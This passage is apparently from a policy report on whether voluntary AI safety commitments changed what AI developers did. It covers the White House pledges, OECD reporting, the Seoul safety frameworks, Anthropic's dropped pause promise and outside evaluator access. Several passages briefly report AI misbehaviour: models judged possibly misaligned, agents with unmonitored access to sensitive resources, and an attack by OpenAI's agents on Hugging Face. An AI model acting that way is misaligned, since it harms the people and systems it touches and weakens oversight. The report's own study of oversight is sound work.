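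One indicator covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who try to steal a model. Wang and colleagues gave a point to any company whose public documents showed that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned one. IBM and Salesforce sell insider-threat services to customers, but neither clearly stated that it used them to protect its own AI, so both got zero. Google, Amazon and OpenAI got zero because the team found no evidence. Palantir got the point automatically because, as far as the team knew, it did not develop frontier models. Two of the 16 companies therefore got the point, but only Anthropic got it on the basis of evidence.

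The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or images and got full marks |
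| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Vague wording, which the team interpreted generously |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 got a point for joining a government consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
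| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The average depends on how one counts Palantir |

For protecting model weights, Wang and colleagues' headline figure is 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed results show 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points in the first and full marks by default in the second. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%. No company earned all three available points based on evidence.

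### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

Wang and colleagues counted a lack of disclosure as failure, even though the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. They acknowledge this and add that a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got zero in that category because it did not show that the exercises covered the risks named in the commitment. Large technology companies generally try to catch employees who steal trade secrets, so some of the zeros for insider threats probably also reflect a lack of disclosure.

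The 64% average for public reporting is easier to interpret, because a company that doesn't report has broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Far fewer published safety test results, which can put customers off.

The score for rewarding people who find flaws in AI is too harsh. The companies promised either to set up such rewards or to add AI to an existing reward programme. Wang and colleagues treated these as two separate indicators, so Google, which extended its existing programme, got only half marks. If either one counts as keeping the promise, half of the companies kept it and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

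Other choices raised the scores. The eight companies that made no audio or images received a total of 32 watermarking points, and Palantir received three more for protecting weights. Without those 35 points, the overall average falls to about 50%. The team also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its message encryption hides child abuse from detection.

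High scores can also mislead, because they depend on companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct, and it called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but its warning applies to any index based on what companies publish about themselves.

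### Why the scores cannot show an effect

Even perfect scores would show only that companies complied with the commitments, not that the commitments changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behaviour before July 2023, and they gave some points for things companies were already doing. They searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI got credit for a reward programme it had launched that April, and the evidence for Salesforce's work on protecting children dates from 2019.

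The study also has no comparison group, because it leaves out developers that did not sign, such as xAI and Mistral. The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes some of them, but it cannot provide the missing baseline because its first edition came out in October 2023, after 15 of the 16 signatories had signed.

A journalist's survey of the companies also did not establish which steps they would have taken anyway. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting.

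Wang and colleagues do not claim to have measured an effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. Such reports would help, though companies have an incentive to present existing plans as responses to the promise.

### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The top six places went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned them points on two indicators about sharing information, but this explains little of the gap, which narrows only from 34 points to about 30 without those indicators.

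Companies that signed earlier also scored higher, but this is nearly the same finding, because the Forum's members are the original seven signatories minus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by then, so its score is not a fair test of whether signing early makes a difference.

The kind of company is a better explanation, so this looks like selection. The White House wrote the commitments with developers of large general-purpose models in mind, and the Forum's members are the leading American ones. Adobe and Scale AI had less to test and less reason to publish long reports. Some members also had these habits before they signed. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks and of the outside experts who had tested it.

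Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month that they promised to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards. The commitments may have led to the Forum, but setting up an industry association takes time, so the companies were probably already planning it when they made the promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute are more convincing evidence of an effect. The government created the institute only after both companies had signed the commitments, and the agreements gave it direct access to their models for risk assessments. The promise to share information with governments may have made these agreements easier to reach. However, the other 14 signatories made the same promise, and Wang and colleagues found no similar arrangement at any of them by the end of 2024, so the two companies' own interest in government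 testing must have mattered a good deal.

### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, its discussions on governing advanced AI, at its May 2023 summit in Japan. In December its ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Many of the code's 11 recommended actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content, overlap with the White House commitments. But companies did not sign the code individually, so at first there was no list of who intended to follow it.

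The G7 asked the OECD to monitor the code's use. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries in 2024. It launched the finished version in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its 39 questions under seven themes: assessing risks, security, documentation for users, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies had to explain their methods rather than just answer yes or no. As with the White House commitments, none of the themes is about market concentration or open weights.

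The OECD publishes each report in full without reviewing or verifying it, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Organisations must attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. If a company exaggerated its testing, the OECD would publish the claim, and a journalist or rival would have to discover the exaggeration.

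### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) responded to the first reports by announcing that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Perset and Fialho Esposito, who analysed the first 20 reports for the organisation, described their findings as preliminary. The OECD had not verified the reports, so the analysis could show only what companies claimed to do.

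Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They concluded that the questionnaire's flexibility attracted many kinds of organisation but made their reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Several marked questions as not applicable, and about a third relied heavily on links to other documents.

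Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. Length is a poor guide to quality, and Anthropic scored higher than Microsoft on the White House commitments. But a customer comparing the two companies' security measures would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had taken fewer measures or had just described them in less detail.

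*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) is the most useful study for evidence of an effect. It is based on interviews with staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Some of the staff had mostly reorganised public information, so their reports disclosed little that was new. Others had to collect new information internally, and many found that this helped departments coordinate and reflect on their practices. The effect is plausible but modest, and the evidence comes from people who had written the reports and might naturally think the work worthwhile.

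Ema and colleagues later showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, and some objected strongly. Rankings would help customers and journalists notice weak reports, and a company that cared about its reputation might then improve. But because reporting is voluntary, a company with a poor ranking could instead stop reporting.

European law may also explain any improvement. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reported that the companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that improved its testing in 2025 may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which carries fines, and simply reported the result under the G7 code.

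The OECD launched a simpler questionnaire in May 2026. Several questions now have boxes to tick as well as space for an explanation, which should make answers easier to compare, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. But *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that companies still do not have to name the risks they face or match each safeguard to a risk.

### Who reports

Thirteen companies promised in February 2025 to take part in the first round of reporting, which had a deadline of 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All of them eventually did, although Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October. That is a good record of compliance, but the promise was easy to keep because the companies could choose how much to disclose.

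The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 in 2026, up to 30 November. It expects organisations to report every year, and by that date 16 of the original 25 had reported again.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | OECD report in 2025 | OECD report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Yes |
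| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 67% | No | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | No | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | No | No |

The companies that reported were already the more open ones. Six White House signatories, the top five in the table and Salesforce, sent the OECD a report in 2025. Wang and colleagues based the White House scores on evidence from before the scheme opened. The six companies' scores average 72%, and those of the ten signatories that did not report average 42%. A comparison of the two groups' transparency in 2026 would therefore show a large gap even if the OECD scheme had changed nothing.

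Meta and Mistral helped to develop the questionnaire, as Ema and colleagues note, but neither had submitted a report by 30 November 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent, but they could not report from China even if they wanted to. Organisations can take part only if their country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related intergovernmental group, or has adopted the OECD's AI principles, and China meets none of these conditions.

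Most of the growth in 2026 came from organisations that do not train frontier models. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, including the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelancing website Malt. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new questionnaire. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which had started the process. As with the New Delhi declaration, the host country's efforts seem to have strongly influenced who joined.

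At the May launch, more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD asked for reports by 1 September, but only about 20 of these organisations had published one by 30 November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. The OECD will now include any reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

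## The Seoul commitments and the conduct of frontier developers

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Because the promise had a deadline and anyone can check whether a company published, it is the clearest test so far of whether a voluntary commitment changes what AI developers do.

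Nine companies published their first framework between the Seoul summit and March 2025, and the promise made at the summit probably prompted several of these frameworks. It did much less to make companies follow what they had published. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the strictest promise in its framework.

### What the companies promised

Companies from more countries signed the Seoul commitments than signed the White House commitments. Besides the leading American developers, the signatories included Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The British government later added four companies to its list: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

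In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless they reduced it. They also promised to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep a model's risks low enough, they promised not to develop or deploy it at all. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed this promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies also repeated the eight White House commitments almost word for word. They promised nothing about market concentration or open weights.

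OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. It rates a model "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

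The commitments leave the companies a lot of freedom. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, with advice from governments "as appropriate". It can also withhold information if publishing it would reveal too many commercial secrets.

The companies agreed that their "approaches", as described in paragraphs one to eight, might evolve, provided they explained the reasons in public. Paragraph four contains the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, so a company could argue that it may drop even this promise as long as it publicly explains why.

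### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, keeps a list of safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list contained 12 frameworks in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, and the same 12 in December.

| First framework | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
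| From the Seoul summit to March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| From March to December 2025 | None | None |
| No full framework by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Of the original 16 companies, three already had a framework, seven published one between the summit and March 2025, and six had still not published a full one by December. Some cases are debatable. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a full framework for severe risks.

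The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, was stricter because it also graded what the companies had written. It found that ten of the 16 had not fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus.

### How much the promise changed

The Seoul promise accounts for at most nine new frameworks, and the best evidence that it mattered is their timing. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs by 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. Six companies from three countries are unlikely to have chosen the same eight days by chance.

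The deadline clearly affected when these companies published, but some of them might have published anyway. The EU's AI Act had become law in 2024, and by that November the first draft of its code of practice included a provision for developers to produce safety frameworks. California's legislature had passed a bill with a similar requirement, though the governor vetoed it. Companies could also see Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gaining a reputation for caution.

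European obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a Californian law took effect in January 2026. If those laws would have produced the same frameworks anyway, the Seoul promise brought the frameworks forward by six to eleven months. This estimate is probably too low for companies such as Naver and G42, which may not come under either law.

Magic is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks, because it published its own in mid-2024, months before it appeared on the British government's list of signatories. Google may be stronger evidence than the table suggests. It published its framework four days before the Seoul summit and may have hurried to have one ready. If so, the commitments had some effect before anyone signed them, and counting only frameworks published after the summit would leave that effect out.

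Comparing signatories with non-signatories provides limited evidence of whether signing changed companies' behaviour. All 12 companies on METR's list signed the commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor appear on the list. But the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, did not publish frameworks either, so signing apparently made no difference within China. Almost every leading developer elsewhere signed, which leaves no good comparison group outside China.

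No new frameworks appeared after March 2025. Companies that missed the deadline got some bad publicity, but nobody could fine them, and the next summit did not set another date. If reputation alone were a strong motive, at least one or two of these companies should have published a framework by December.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 frameworks include each part of the Seoul promise. All 12 describe safeguards for releasing models, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

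Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. Three of these six companies had frameworks before the summit, so by this measure the Seoul promise led at most three new companies to publish everything they had agreed to. The Midas Project considered Meta's framework incomplete, which would lower that maximum to two.

Some of the other frameworks have little to do with catastrophic risk. Cohere had promised a framework about severe risks from frontier models, but its framework mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. xAI includes numerical thresholds in its framework, but says that it "may utilize" them.

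Several companies added exceptions that are not in the Seoul text and that let them drop a safeguard without breaking their own frameworks. Meta promised to secure a dangerous model as far as was "commercially practicable", which could excuse almost any failure to spend money on security. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

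### Late and missing safety reports

Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. To check this, outsiders mostly have to rely on the safety reports that developers publish with new models, usually called system cards or model cards. Several of these were late or missing soon after the Paris deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but anyone who paid for its chatbot could use it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI had promised to finish its draft framework within three months but took six. It also released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, in July and waited until August to publish a model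 card.

Not all of these delays clearly breach the commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but they did not promise a report with every model or set a deadline. A company may also have tested a model properly and been slow to write up the results. Still, a safety report is much more useful if it comes out before millions of people start using the model.

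The best example of a safety framework changing a company's conduct comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards once a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced these safeguards, including classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, though this is the company's assessment of its own work. Anthropic also adopted the policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the example is evidence for the effect of safety frameworks in general more than for the effect of the Seoul commitments.

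Even Anthropic did not follow through perfectly. In August 2026 it disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses from the same report, including one in which AI agents had unmonitored and unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Outsiders know about these failures because Anthropic published them. A company that reports less may have had just as many, so counting known lapses would unfairly favour the most secretive developers.

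### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic also wrote, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes, that its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials produced results. Second, governments had done little, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one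 company to achieve alone. For example, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had concluded that no developer could currently protect its models against the most capable state hackers.

Competition was behind much of this. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic expected that if it paused and its rivals did not, it would fall behind and lose influence over how the technology developed. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger huge costs or a pause.

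Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against state hackers into its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Critics saw this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that some outsiders now considered all safety commitments by AI companies worthless, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering new reports in return. They added that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

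But Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The first version of the policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second had a broader exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. After some initial alarm, Williams and Freund decided it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would not honour. This is reasonable, although many people had taken the promise seriously for more than two years, and Anthropic had benefited from their trust.

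Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. It had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and the Seoul text has no exception for reckless competitors. But the signatories could change their approaches if they published their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length.

The episode fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper cooperation needs more enforcement. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were manageable, and withdrew it when those for the next level looked likely to be very burdensome. A joint promise by all the leading developers would reduce the disadvantage of being the only one to stop. The 2026 proposals for shared capability limits are based on this idea.

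Anthropic did later slow down, but for other reasons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. The two companies responded similarly even though only Anthropic had dropped a pause commitment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders could at least check Anthropic's new risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report about whether AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk very low, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

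In its 186-page second report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

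Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, which makes the criticism more credible. However, the review was fairly limited because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for the review.

Their reasoning matters for any promise that depends on thresholds. If the risk is low only because the models are not capable enough, the next model may raise it. The developer would then need either much better safeguards or a reason to stop. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop.

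METR returned to automated R&D in November with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If specialists with access to internal data can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, governments and journalists have little chance of catching a company that ignores one.

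Anthropic also says it published three more versions of its policy between April and May 2026, and the August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may be improvements, but they make it harder to hold the company to what it said earlier.

### Access for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same days later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that several companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These pledges go well beyond the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

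Anthropic began giving six METR staff this access in October. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo has six staff inside OpenAI, but on different terms from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months |
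| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is told |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic cannot veto publication | OpenAI cannot ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publish such limits an essential part of the agreement.

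The other projects at OpenAI are also limited. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will mostly report to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

Researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were not yet standards for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had limited its access, and Nightingale's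 researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding as a result (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly kept its White House pledge but fell short of Altman's. The difference is mostly in the wording. Nearly any arrangement with an outside evaluator counts as a partnership, but "employee-like access" is specific enough that a critic can compare it with the actual terms and find them lacking.

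Anthropic's arrangement has problems too. METR's first assessment under the closer access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence so that competitors couldn't use it to speed up their work. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

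In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this trust is misplaced because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not make its work useless, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once.

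According to Cotra, a more basic difficulty is that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor can confirm or refute, whereas financial audits rely on agreed rules for what a company's books should contain. Better access will not fully solve this problem until researchers agree on how to measure the risks.

The summit commitments are also unlikely to have led to this access. NPR reports that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the website Hugging Face, which caused wide public concern. OpenAI was also responding to Anthropic. The attack and Anthropic's example explain the timing much better than commitments made two years earlier.

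### From frameworks to law

Three sets of rules call for large developers to write safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Two state laws require the frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

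| Seoul promise | EU code of practice | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one |
| Set risk thresholds | Define measurable levels of risk | Define and assess thresholds |
| Follow the framework | Required | Required |
| Do not develop or deploy if risks are too high | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No equivalent |
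| No penalty | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of global revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |

Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules, which helps explain the similarity. METR's comparison places passages from the frameworks next to matching passages from the EU code and the California law. Anthropic, which supported the California bill, says its original policy was partly meant to encourage such laws.

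The Seoul summit's contribution is less clear. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. California's earlier bill, which would have required developers to write safety protocols, was before the legislature in February 2024, three months before the summit. Lawmakers could have copied the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google even if the summit had never taken place.

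The summit probably contributed most by making frameworks more common. When only three companies had one, their competitors could argue that a legal requirement would be impractical or would favour those three. That was harder to argue in 2025, when Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published frameworks too. This is an inference about politics, and it would be stronger if legislators had said the Seoul commitments changed their minds.

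The new laws are likely to change conduct more than the original promise did. They cover developers that missed the Seoul deadline or never signed, if their models and revenue are large enough. Mistral, for example, ignored the deadline but later signed the EU code. California requires companies to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a developer that skips a test it promised to run can now face a fine. On this evidence, the most important effect of the frameworks has been to give legislators a template, but the companies that wrote the first frameworks in 2023 deserve more credit for that than the Seoul summit does.

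American legislators left the hardest commitment, the promise to stop when risks are unacceptable, voluntary. California requires companies to describe their thresholds and safeguards but does not forbid them from releasing a model that fails their own standards for acceptable risk. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Companies therefore have a legal duty to do what most of the large ones were already doing.

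A legal duty to follow their own frameworks may also encourage companies to promise less, because a prosecutor can enforce a precise commitment more easily than a vague one. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the Californian law took effect, but it did not give the law as a reason. The law is also a less likely explanation because Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and uses its Responsible Scaling Policy for more ambitious goals.

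## Joint limits on AI development and competition law

Each company that made the Seoul commitments decided alone when to hold back a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that the top labs agree on common limits instead. Common limits would reduce each lab's fear of falling behind, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for dropping its promise to pause. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Depending on its design, a joint limit could help smaller developers catch up or make it too expensive for them to compete.

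### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, published ten principles for AI. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, as Constantin reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

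None of the ten headline principles mentions market concentration or open weights. The two closest to the subject of competition are "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" and "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly". A monopolist could follow both by answering to courts and regulators and offering a good free chatbot. The drafters also listed practical implications under each principle. Under accountability, for example, they wrote that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security (Thesis9, *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?*, 2026).

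The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists no signatories. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people contributed to the text, which does not mean the companies endorsed it. It quotes only one AI developer, OpenAI, whose head of government partnerships, George Osborne, said "we welcome" the principles. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called them an "important initiative", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

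Some news reports went further. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the companies "signatories", citing the BBC. The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper, reported in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had "agreed" to the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) used the phrase "developed with", which is closer to Ditchley's own account.

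The difference matters because nobody monitors what companies do about the principles, as Thesis9 points out, so any effect has to come through reputation. To accuse Nvidia of breaking a commitment, a critic first has to show that Nvidia made one.

The British government wants a firmer agreement between states. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will ratify a global agreement at their Manchester summit that November. His proposal, the Manchester Compact, would include independent safety checks, incident reporting and provision for humans to intervene (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at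 Center*, 2026). The government is putting this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), but Burnham has warned that waiting until the summit would be too slow.

### The proposals of November 2026

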